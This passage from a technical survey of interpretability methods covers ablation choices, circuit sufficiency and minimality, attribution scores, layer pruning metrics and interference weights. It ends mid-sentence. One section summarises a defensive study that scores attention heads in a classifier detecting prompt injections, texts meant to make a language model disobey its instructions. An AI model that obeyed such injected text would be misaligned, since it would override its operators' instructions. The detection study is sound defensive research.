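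A third option is optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced to separate two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation with a constant deletes the information it carried about the input. The constant can also mislead later parts of the model, for example by making them respond as if they had received a different input. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Setting B to zero in the example causes only spoofing, because B is the same on every input and so carries no information to delete.

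To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested the method on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. For the median attention head or feedforward block, optimal ablation increased the loss 33% as much as mean ablation did and 11% as much as zero ablation did. So most of the damage from mean ablation on this task was spoofing.

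This matters less for Knittel and Pfister's neuron-level test. If $Z$ is constant, the mean is the constant that minimises the squared error in the pre-activation. A different constant can be best for the target's output, because the output is a nonlinear function of the pre-activation. In the example, replacing A's contribution with its mean of 1 keeps the target's output at 0 on all inputs, which gives a mean squared error of 1. Replacing it with 2.5 gives an output of 0.5 on every input and reduces the error to 0.75. In the all-layer test, better constants might therefore allow similar perplexity with fewer terms.

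Later studies show that the choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion about a circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced activations outside a circuit with activations from an altered prompt. When it used mean activations instead, the accuracy of two circuits for a task about docstrings (comments that document a function in code) fell to 0.00, while another circuit kept an accuracy of 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits specialised for certain inputs appeared to have an advantage. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the ablation used activations from other inputs, but in no model when it used means.

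Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Knittel and Pfister did not report a version of their test with another kind of ablation, so it is unknown how much their percentages depend on the means.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal sets

The experiments test whether the top terms are sufficient, meaning that the target behaves normally when only those terms vary. Knittel and Pfister say they did not establish that these terms are necessary, meaning that removing them and keeping everything else would disrupt the target.

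A term can be sufficient without being necessary if another term has the same effect. Suppose the example had a second copy of A. Each copy contributes 4 on input 4 and nothing on inputs 1 to 3, so its average is 1. If we fix one copy at its average, the other still makes the target fire on input 4 and on no other input. Each copy is sufficient to determine when the target fires, so neither is necessary.

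In a real model, sets with little importance can also do well in sufficiency tests. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a selected circuit of attention heads with a group of heads labelled near-zero, in a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. When the researchers kept only one group and set the remaining heads to zero, faithfulness was 69.9 for the near-zero group and 64.0 for the circuit. But removing the near-zero group had an effect of only 5.6, compared with 16.0 for the circuit. The researchers suggest that redundancy or the removal of interfering heads could explain the near-zero group's high faithfulness score.

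Removing many components tends to harm a model regardless of what those components do, so necessity tests need a comparison. Li and Subramani compared removing a task's circuit with removing a random set of the same size and composition. They found that circuits of individual neurons were important for most of their six tasks, even though neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. If the inputs to a single neuron also change this much between examples, choosing terms separately for each example could make Knittel and Pfister's sets much smaller.

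Removing components one at a time can miss backups, which may seem unimportant until the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main set of components first, then measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component.

Ahmad and colleagues describe another reason ablation can understate importance. Some later neurons always counteract an earlier neuron's effect on the output. When the earlier neuron's signal is removed, they counteract less, which partly makes up for the loss. Knittel and Pfister's neuron-level test avoids this problem because the remaining terms keep their original activations, but their all-layer test does not.

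A sufficient set can also contain components it doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of minimal circuit. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that works.

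In the example, the set A, C and D is locally minimal if the target has to match exactly and all other terms stay at their means. Removing any one of the three causes an error. But the set is not subset-minimal, because removing C and D together causes no error.

Checking even local minimality would take a lot of computation for a language model. Hadad and colleagues describe a procedure that can require a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components. For one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, that is on the order of 1.8 billion tests.

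*Circuit Condensation* reports results for all three properties on the IOI task. The researchers first trained models further so that fewer connections carried each behaviour. Median accuracy was 0.52 after removing a whole circuit and 0.98 after removing the same number of random connections, so a circuit's connections were necessary as a group. But typically only 15% of them mattered individually. In the seven cases where the researchers could check every subset, five circuits contained a smaller one that also worked.

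### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Even a small circuit that gives the right answers may work differently from the original model. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. They pruned each model to the parts needed for a simple task and got circuits about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely reproduced this result with small two-layer models but found several signs that the circuits misrepresented the models.

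Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit that completes sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when", a task the model had no reason to learn. The method found a circuit of about 30 units with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about 10 units. The pruning method can therefore assemble a circuit for a task that the original model does not perform.

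Other circuits performed a real task in the wrong way. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always included one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the original model was right on 81% of such sentences. Some units also responded to different things in the pruned model than in the original.

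Knittel and Pfister's method is less prone to these errors. Drori's pruning searched for any set of units that gave the right answers, while Knittel and Pfister rank terms with a fixed formula and compare the result with the neuron's own pre-activation. They also use the original $Z$, which avoids a problem Drori found, in which the final normalisation magnifies the few terms left after pruning. When Drori kept the normalisation at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

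The all-layer test is weaker evidence, because a model could reach a similar perplexity through different internal computations. Either test can also miss important ablated terms if their effects cancel. A comment on Drori's post proposes restoring some of the ablated components, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible. In the example, restoring C without D would reveal that the two had been cancelling. Knittel and Pfister did not report such a test.

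## Choices that change the ranking

The variance-based score is one of many ways to measure a term's influence. Researchers must choose whether to keep the sign, whether to use one input or average over many, what baseline to measure from, how to compare vectors, and whether to convert the results to shares. In the four-input example, each of the four terms ranks first under at least one reasonable score and last under another.

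### Sign, inputs and baseline

Let $k_s(n)$ be the contribution of component $s$ on input $n$, and $\bar{k}_s$ its average over the four inputs.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on input 1 | $k_s(1)$ | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | B, D, A, C |
| Its size | $\lvert k_s(1) \rvert$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | B, C = D, A |
| Contribution on input 4 | $k_s(4)$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C, D |
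| Input 1, from the mean | $k_s(1) - \bar{k}_s$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | D, B, A = C |
| Input 4, from the mean | $k_s(4) - \bar{k}_s$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | A, C, B, D |
| Average contribution | $\bar{k}_s$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | B, A, C = D |
| Average size | mean of $\lvert k_s \rvert$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | B, A = C = D |
| Average distance from the mean | mean of $\lvert k_s - \bar{k}_s \rvert$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, C = D, B |
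| Variance | mean of $(k_s - \bar{k}_s)^2$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, C = D, B |

A signed score shows whether a term pushed the target up or down, which a researcher needs to know to explain why a neuron fired or stayed silent. An unsigned score is enough for deciding which terms to keep.

A score for one input describes only that input, so A can rank first on input 4 and contribute nothing on input 1. Averaging over inputs gives a more general description, but positive and negative contributions cancel. C and D both average zero even though each moves the target by 1 on every input. Averaging absolute values avoids this. Another option is to average only over inputs where the component and the target are both active, which ranks A first with a score of 4.

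The baseline determines what counts as no influence. As with zero and mean ablation, B matters a lot when measured from zero but not at all when measured from the mean. The mean depends on the dataset, so if every text resembled input 4, A would also score zero. The baseline can also be a single contrasting input. Measured from input 1, the contributions on input 4 are 4, 0, 2 and −2.

Signed distances from the mean always average to zero, so a score over many inputs has to use absolute values or squares. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large changes. Component A scores 1.5 times as high as component C by average absolute distance and three times as high by variance.

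### Direction, length and distance

All these scores use projection, the dot product of a term with the target's input weights. Other scores compare whole vectors and don't use the target's weights. To compare the two kinds, suppose the stream has two coordinates and no normalisation, and the target reads only the first coordinate. On input 4, suppose the four terms are A = (4, 0), B = (3, 2), C = (1, 6) and D = (−1, −4). Their first coordinates are the contributions from before, and their sum is $x = (7, 4)$.

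| Measure | Formula for a term $t$ | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the target | $\langle w, t \rangle$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C, D |
| Length | $\lVert t \rVert_2$ | 4 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 4.1 | C, D, A, B |
| Closeness to the sum | $\max(0, \lVert x \rVert_1 - \lVert x - t \rVert_1)$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | B, A, C, D |
| Projection on the sum | $\langle x, t \rangle / \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.35 | C, B, A, D |

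Ranking by Euclidean length, $\lVert t \rVert_2$, puts C first because of C's large second coordinate, which has no effect on this target. Length is useful for finding components that write a lot to the stream, but it doesn't show whether anything reads what they write.

Closeness uses $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, so each coordinate contributes to a term's score separately. If a term's coordinate has the same sign as the sum's and is no larger in absolute value, it contributes its full size. If it is larger, it contributes the size of the sum's coordinate minus the excess. C's second coordinate is 6 and the sum's is 4, so it contributes 2, and C's first coordinate contributes 1. A coordinate with the opposite sign lowers the score, and a term with a negative total gets zero.

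This rule can give large opposing terms a score of zero. In a stream with one coordinate and two terms, 10 and −7, the sum is 3. The formula gives −4 for the first term and −7 for the second, so both score zero even though the first is larger than the sum.

Projection on the sum keeps the sign, and its values always add up to 1. When terms are merged, the score of the merged term is the sum of their separate scores. For example, C and D together make the vector (0, 2), which scores 0.12. Lengths do not add in this way, since C and D have lengths of 6.1 and 4.1 but the merged vector has a length of only 2.

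The last choice is whether to divide the scores by their total. Dividing by a positive total leaves the order within one input unchanged, but it changes comparisons between inputs. B contributes 3 on both input 1 and input 4, which is 100% of the total on input 1 and 43% on input 4. If the total includes the bias, it is −2 on input 1, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order. Dividing by the sum of the sizes avoids the reversal, but it can change rankings over a dataset. By average size, A ties with C and D. By average share of each input's sum, A gets 11% and C and D get 18% each. A falls to last place because its only contribution comes on an input where the sum of the sizes is large.

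### A dot product with one neuron

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, scored attention heads by a signed projection on one input, measured from zero. They studied which heads activate next-token neurons, late-layer neurons whose output vectors align closely with the embedding of one token. For each neuron, they chose the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most. On each text, they took the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights. They called a head active if its score was two standard deviations above the mean.

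Their formula omits $Z$, but including it wouldn't change which heads pass on a single text, because every head's score would be divided by the same number. Because the threshold is one-sided, a head that strongly suppresses the neuron can never count as active.

A head that contributes the same large amount on every text would also pass every time. Neo and colleagues kept only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's texts. This removes constant contributors, much as measuring from the mean would. They then had GPT-4 describe how the texts on which a head was active differed from those on which it was not. For example, one head in GPT-2 Large activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in rankings ("number one") and from another in phrases like "passport number".

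The descriptions predicted when a head would be active on new texts only slightly better than random guessing, with an average score of about 0.575 compared with about 0.5. When the researchers set individual heads to zero, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head had been active. This difference was statistically significant in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads perform the same function or compensate when one is removed. A high dot product with one neuron also guarantees little about the output, because many other components affect the same token. Knittel and Pfister later extended this kind of dot product to every feedforward neuron.

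### Closeness to the sum

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each input token contributes to a layer's output, rather than to a particular neuron. They split the output of an attention block, including the stream that bypasses the heads, into one vector per input token and scored each token by the length of its vector.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons to replace this measure. First, the outputs of an attention block tend to point in similar directions, while the vectors that sum to them are more spread out, especially in early layers. A long vector may therefore point away from the output it helps form. Second, a few coordinates of the stream have unusually large values, which dominate any measure that squares each coordinate.

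Their method, ALTI, uses closeness to the sum and converts the results to shares. If $t_j$ is the vector from token $j$ and $y$ is the block's output, the token's contribution is

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0, \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - t_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0, \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - t_k \rVert_1)}$$

ALTI combines these shares across layers to score the input tokens for a whole prediction. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, models that read a whole text at once. In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. In another, they kept only those tokens. ALTI did better than the gradient-based methods on all the models and datasets, most clearly on long reviews.

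ALTI leaves out the feedforward blocks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that these blocks can also considerably affect how information mixes, and it introduces Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole layer.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, added the feedforward blocks in a different way and applied the closeness formula to GPT-2 Small and Llama 2. They wanted to find the parts of a model that matter for one prediction. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the stream vectors at each position, taken after every attention block and every feedforward block. Its edges are the terms that add up to each node. To extract the important routes, they

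1. start from the final stream vector at the position that predicts the next token;
2. split it into the terms added at the latest block, and compute each term's share by closeness;
3. keep the terms whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04;
4. repeat the last two steps from the stream vectors that the kept terms came from, down to the embeddings.

The method scores only two terms at a feedforward block, the block's output and the stream before it. At an attention block, it scores one term for each combination of head and earlier position, plus the stream. Ferrando and Voita point out that feedforward blocks usually get higher shares than heads because the method divides attention finely and leaves each feedforward block whole. They suggest that separate thresholds for heads and feedforward blocks could help but did not try them.

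Extracting the routes takes only one run of the model. On the IOI task, extraction took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated search that replaces activations one at a time took 8 minutes. The routes contained most of the attention heads that earlier researchers had found by replacing activations, along with several others that appeared for almost every prompt.

These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on contrasting prompts with three different names. The model uses general-purpose heads for almost any text, so they count as important when the baseline is zero, but using a similar prompt as the baseline leaves only the heads specific to the task.

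The choice of contrasting prompt can also change the result. In another task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. When the first year in the contrasting prompts ended in 01, the same heads were important in both sets of prompts, because the model still needed a number above 01. When it ended in 00, the heads specialised for the task became less important.

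*The Same But Different* (2024) used the routes in a study of multilingual models, together with a method that replaces activations. According to the paper, the routes don't need carefully matched pairs of prompts, but they produce larger circuits with more generic components. Chen and colleagues, whose own method uses signed credit, raise a more basic limitation: the scores that the routes give to input tokens are never negative and don't depend on which output token one asks about. Closeness compares each term with the whole stream, so if a model is about to predict "Mary" with "John" a close second, the routes are the same for either name.

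### Projection on the sum

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) also measures contributions against their sum, but keeps their sign. It splits each BERT output vector into four terms: the input embedding, the total attention output, the total feedforward output, and the biases. Each term's score is its dot product with the full output vector, divided by that vector's squared length.

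This share is computed the same way as a covariance share of a sum's variance, but over the coordinates of one vector instead of over many inputs. The feedforward term had a share of 0.4 or more in most layers, while the attention term never averaged above 0.3. At the output, the biases accounted for as much as 23% and the input embedding for about 4.5%.

Mickus and colleagues also had BERT predict missing words from only some of the terms. The first column below uses BERT's own output weights, and the second uses new output weights trained for each combination of terms.

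| Terms used | Accuracy with BERT's weights | Accuracy with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.36% | 53.77% |
| Attention | 39.64% | 49.28% |
| Biases | 4.44% | 9.72% |
| Feedforward and biases | 48.78% | 53.69% |
| All four | 57.33% | 55.69% |

The feedforward term makes up the largest share of the output vector, but on its own it has almost no accuracy with BERT's weights. New weights recover most of the accuracy, so the term contains information about the missing word, but BERT's own weights can use it only when the biases are present. The biases carry little information themselves, so removing them mainly shifts the vector away from the inputs BERT's output weights were trained on. Zero ablation has the same problem, and 1.36% therefore underestimates what the feedforward blocks do. Still, a term's share of the output vector was a poor guide to its accuracy with either set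 of weights. With new weights, attention came close to the feedforward term's accuracy despite its much smaller share.

### Multiplying size by direction

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried to combine the two approaches. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disobey its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ on input $x$ is

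$$S_{k,h}(x) = \Delta_{k,h}(x) \, C_{k,h}(x) \, \alpha_k(x)$$

$\Delta$ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the weights for the two classes, so it is positive if the head pushes towards "injection" and negative if it pushes towards "benign". $C$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, computed with the ALTI formula, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share among all the layers. The reasoning is that a head should count as influential only if it pushes towards one class and makes up a noticeable part of the stream.

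Multiplying the projections by the closeness shares counts size twice, because a head that writes a longer vector gets a larger projection and usually a larger share too. It also removes some opposing terms. In the two-coordinate example, the products are 1.33 for A, 1.25 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D. D lowers the target by 1, but it scores zero because its closeness is zero. The products also no longer add up to the target.

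Bouger and colleagues tested the score on about 30,000 texts, a third of them attacks. They ablated the six heads that scored highest for attacks the classifier caught, then did the same for harmless texts it let through. They compared the full score with the projection alone and the share alone. The table gives the number of correct answers lost, so a negative number is a gain.

| Heads chosen for | Score | Attacks lost | Harmless texts lost | Drop in F1 |
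|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Full | 257 | −50 | 0.014 |
| Caught attacks | Projection | 161 | −32 | 0.009 |
| Caught attacks | Share | 117 | −8 | 0.007 |
| Harmless texts | Full | 138 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Harmless texts | Projection | 273 | −47 | 0.015 |
| Harmless texts | Share | 130 | 8 | 0.009 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines missed attacks and false alarms. For caught attacks, the heads selected by the full score were the most damaging. For harmless texts, the heads selected by projection alone caused the largest drop in F1, but this was because the classifier missed more attacks, and it got more harmless texts right. The heads selected by the full score did reduce the number of harmless texts classified correctly, but only by 9 out of about 20,000, almost the same as with the share alone.

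The evidence for multiplying is therefore mixed. The largest loss was under 3% of the attacks, and the experiment included no comparison with six randomly chosen heads. Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy in the classifier.

### A small change can be crucial

Researchers who prune models often rank whole layers by how much they change the stream. For each token, they compare the stream before the layer, $x$, with the stream after it, $x'$:

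$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\langle x, x' \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert x' \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. A layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual reasoning that such a layer does very little, so it is safer to remove. *GatePrune* (2025) describes how an earlier method, ShortGPT, used the score to remove 4 of the 40 layers of Llama 13B while keeping comparable accuracy.

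*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that a layer can have the lowest relevance score and still be essential. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any positive number, however small, one can construct a transformer that answers every question in the dataset correctly and has a layer whose score equals that number. All the other layers score higher, yet removing this one makes every answer wrong.

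In the construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, which the researchers call a snowball effect. The other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer, which raises their scores. For example, suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 0.1). The cosine similarity is 0.99995, so the layer scores 0.00005. But if a later neuron has input weights (0, 100), the layer contributes 10 to it. A score has to include the neuron's weights, not just the stream, to reflect this contribution.

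The proof shows only that such a transformer exists, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers from trained models. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo has a very low cosine score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Layer 16 is an extreme case, but the score was also unreliable in general. The researchers compared it with the change in accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three models. The correlation had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Matching the exact rank among 28 layers is a strict test, but this was only slightly better than random ranking, which would be wrong about 96% of the time. By their looser standard, which counts only serious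 errors, cosine similarity was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

An alternative to ranking layers by cosine similarity is to remove each layer and measure the loss of accuracy directly. One study used both methods to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B, choosing layers separately for each of eight benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5% with the direct measure and to 59.5% with cosine similarity. The direct measure took an average of 4.6 hours, compared with 9 minutes for cosine similarity.

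The direct measure is also more sensitive to the choice of inputs. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and 1% on a set of programming tasks. When the researchers averaged the direct measure over general web text to choose one set of layers for all eight benchmarks, accuracy fell to 50.2%, well below the roughly 60% for cosine similarity, a cruder score.

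These experiments removed whole layers, so their results include indirect effects, which scores for direct contributions can't measure. But Knittel and Pfister's ranking by variance alone, which also ignores the target, did badly for direct contributions too.

### Which question each choice answers

The right score depends on what a researcher wants to know, and sometimes on the kind of target. For example, Chen and colleagues use vector length when the target is a feedforward block. When the target is an attention head, they use the spread of contributions across positions, because adding the same amount to every attention score does not change the attention weights.

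| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| What pushed the target up or down on this input? | Signed contribution, measured from zero |
| Why does this input differ from a typical or contrasting one? | Signed contribution minus its average, or minus its value on the contrasting input |
| Which terms could stay at their averages across a dataset? | Average squared distance from the mean |
| How much does a component write? | Vector length |
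| What makes up the stream, whatever reads it later? | Projection on the sum, or closeness to it |
| Does a term supply more of the total on one input than on another? | Share of the total |
| How strongly would the target respond to a change in a component? | Alignment, if only the direct effect matters |

How strongly a later activation responds to a change in a component is easy to confuse with how much the component matters in practice. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately. To measure the response, the researchers shift an attention head's output by two standard deviations of its normal variation in each direction, then divide the difference in a later activation by four to get the change per standard deviation. To measure importance, they replace the head's whole output with its average and record how much the model's preference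 for the correct answer falls. Both measurements include indirect effects.

The choice of unit also affects the ranking. In the four-input example, B has the strongest effect per unit of activation, but its activation never changes, so its standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a unit.

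## From weights to effects on the output

A large alignment between two components means that the first would strongly affect the second if it were active. But the first may never be active, and even if it is, the model's output may not change. Alignment alone did almost as well as the full score in three of Knittel and Pfister's models, but that test compared pre-activations, not the model's output. Researchers at Anthropic have traced how individual weights affect a model's predictions, and found that some large weights have almost no effect and others make the predictions worse.

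### Interference weights

Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in the residual stream, called a feature. A model can represent more features than the stream has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is known as superposition. These overlaps also connect unrelated features.

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a stream with only two dimensions and copy each one to its own output. The best arrangement spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then 1, and the weight to each of the other outputs is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the outputs before the nonlinearity are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the unwanted weights don't affect the result. But if the first two features are both active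 with a value of 1, each of their outputs falls to 0.5. The network can tolerate this error if the two features rarely occur together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this kind and called the unwanted connections interference weights. They trained one network, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

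Interference can be defined in two ways. The first is the difference between a network's actual weights and the weights it would ideally have. Under the second, a weight is interference if it doesn't help the model's predictions, as measured by its effect on the loss (the prediction error that training reduces). The two definitions can disagree, because a useful weight can still differ from its ideal value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a virtual weight as a mixture of the intended connection and contributions from every overlapping feature, in proportion to the overlap.

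### Fixed weights between transcoder features

Researchers have to find features before they can study the weights between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to find them. A transcoder is a wide layer of ReLU units trained to give the same output as a feedforward block, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive on any one input. Each unit serves as a feature, with an encoder vector that acts as its input weights and a decoder vector that is its output vector.

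As with neurons, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times an alignment, which here is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Sparse autoencoders don't provide a fixed alignment for a connection that runs through a feedforward block, because its strength depends on which neurons are active.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these connections in nine blind case studies. They picked random features in a GPT-2 Small transcoder and guessed what kind of text activated them, without looking at the text. For one feature, the strongest inputs came from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses, and the researchers correctly guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations. They judged five guesses correct, two mostly correct and two wrong. One of the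 five correct guesses was that the feature was largely uninterpretable. The case studies also used activations on particular inputs, so they don't show how much the weights alone would reveal.

Chance overlaps are likely to be common at this scale. Each transcoder in GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features in a 768-dimensional residual stream, which gives about 604 million pairs between two layers. If all the vectors were random and had length 1, a typical dot product would be about 0.04 in size, but the largest would be above 0.2. Real feature vectors are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

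Ameisen and colleagues found signs of interference in an 18-layer model whose transcoder had up to 10 million features. Many of the largest virtual weights from a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked which pairs among 1,000 features were active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones joined features that were never active on the same token. They call this suggestive, because a larger sample might have included tokens where both features were active.

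### Weighting by coactivation

Ameisen and colleagues tried two ways to filter out interference. First, they studied only the features that are active on a narrow task, two-digit addition, and most of the connections made sense. Second, they multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic that shows how active the source is when the target is active.

Let $a_s$ be the activation of the source, $a_t$ the activation of the target, and $V_{st}$ the virtual weight between them. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Ameisen and colleagues credit to Dunefsky and colleagues, is

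$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big] \, V_{st}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all inputs, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average contribution, counting only inputs where the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues also introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more weight to inputs where the target is strongly active:

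$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t \, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

In the four-input example, the target is active only on input 4, with an activation of 2, so its average activation is 0.5. A also has an activation of 2 on input 4, so the average in the ERA formula is 2/4 = 0.5, and A's ERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For TWERA, the average product of the two activations is 4/4 = 1. Dividing by the target's average activation of 0.5 gives 2, and multiplying by the alignment of 2 gives 4.

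| Term | Alignment | ERA | TWERA | Variance-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Token embedding B | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention dimension C | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention dimension D | 1 | −0.25 | −1 | 1 |

ERA and TWERA both rank A above B, although B has the larger alignment. B still ranks second because both scores measure contributions from zero, so a constant term counts. Only input 4 of the four inputs counts, so TWERA equals each term's contribution on that input, and ERA is a quarter of it.

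The two scores can rank sources differently when the target is active on several inputs. Suppose a target has an activation of 10 on one input and 1 on each of nine others. One source contributes 5 on the first input and nothing elsewhere, and another contributes 1 on each of the other nine. ERA ranks the second source higher because its contributions add up to 9, compared with 5 for the first, while TWERA ranks the first source higher, 2.6 to 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues prefer TWERA's weighting because weak activations of a feature often have several unrelated causes.

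Ranking by TWERA made the games feature's connections easier to interpret. It kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for the sport ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But it also gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, so it did more than remove large interference weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticises TWERA as an unreliable measure of the weights themselves because it depends on the dataset. Some dependence on data is hard to avoid, though, since the weights alone don't show which features occur together.

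### Why coactivation misses inhibition

ERA and TWERA can't detect a source that completely prevents the target from firing. Suppose the example has a fifth input, on which A, B, C and D have the same activations as on input 4. A new neuron E, with an alignment of −6, has an activation of 1 on this input and 0 on the others. E lowers the target's pre-activation on input 5 from 2 to −4, so the target is inactive.

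E and the target are never active together, so E's ERA and TWERA are both zero. A weaker inhibitor would get a negative score, since the target would still fire a little while the inhibitor was active. ERA and TWERA therefore fail to detect inhibition when it is most effective. The variance-based score does detect it, because E's activation has a variance of 0.16 over the five inputs. This gives E a score of 36 × 0.16 = 5.76, the highest of all.

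Another way to detect inhibition is to remove the source's contribution and recalculate the target's activation. On input 5, the activation would rise from 0 to 2. Turner, Wu and Batson use this kind of calculation in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues wanted to measure how each virtual weight affects a real language model's predictions. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on English text and code. It has no normalisation, which avoids the complications with $Z$. They replaced its feedforward block with a 4,096-feature transcoder and added the transcoder's errors back so the output stayed the same.

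They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model has 5,120 possible inputs, made up of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Most of the weights come from the attention heads, each of which has its own set.

| Virtual weights | Number in millions |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21 |
| Inputs to logits, through attention | 84 |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21 |
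| Inputs to features, through attention | 84 |
| Features to logits | 17 |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 105 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the 2.9 million parameters of the original model.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the probabilities of the next token. If $\delta$ is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and $p$ is the list of output probabilities, then

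$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\delta)\big]$$

$\text{Var}_p(\delta)$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount. The formula uses Fisher information to approximate the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result is in nats, the same unit as the loss.

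For a weight $w$ that leads from a source with activation $a_s$ to the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

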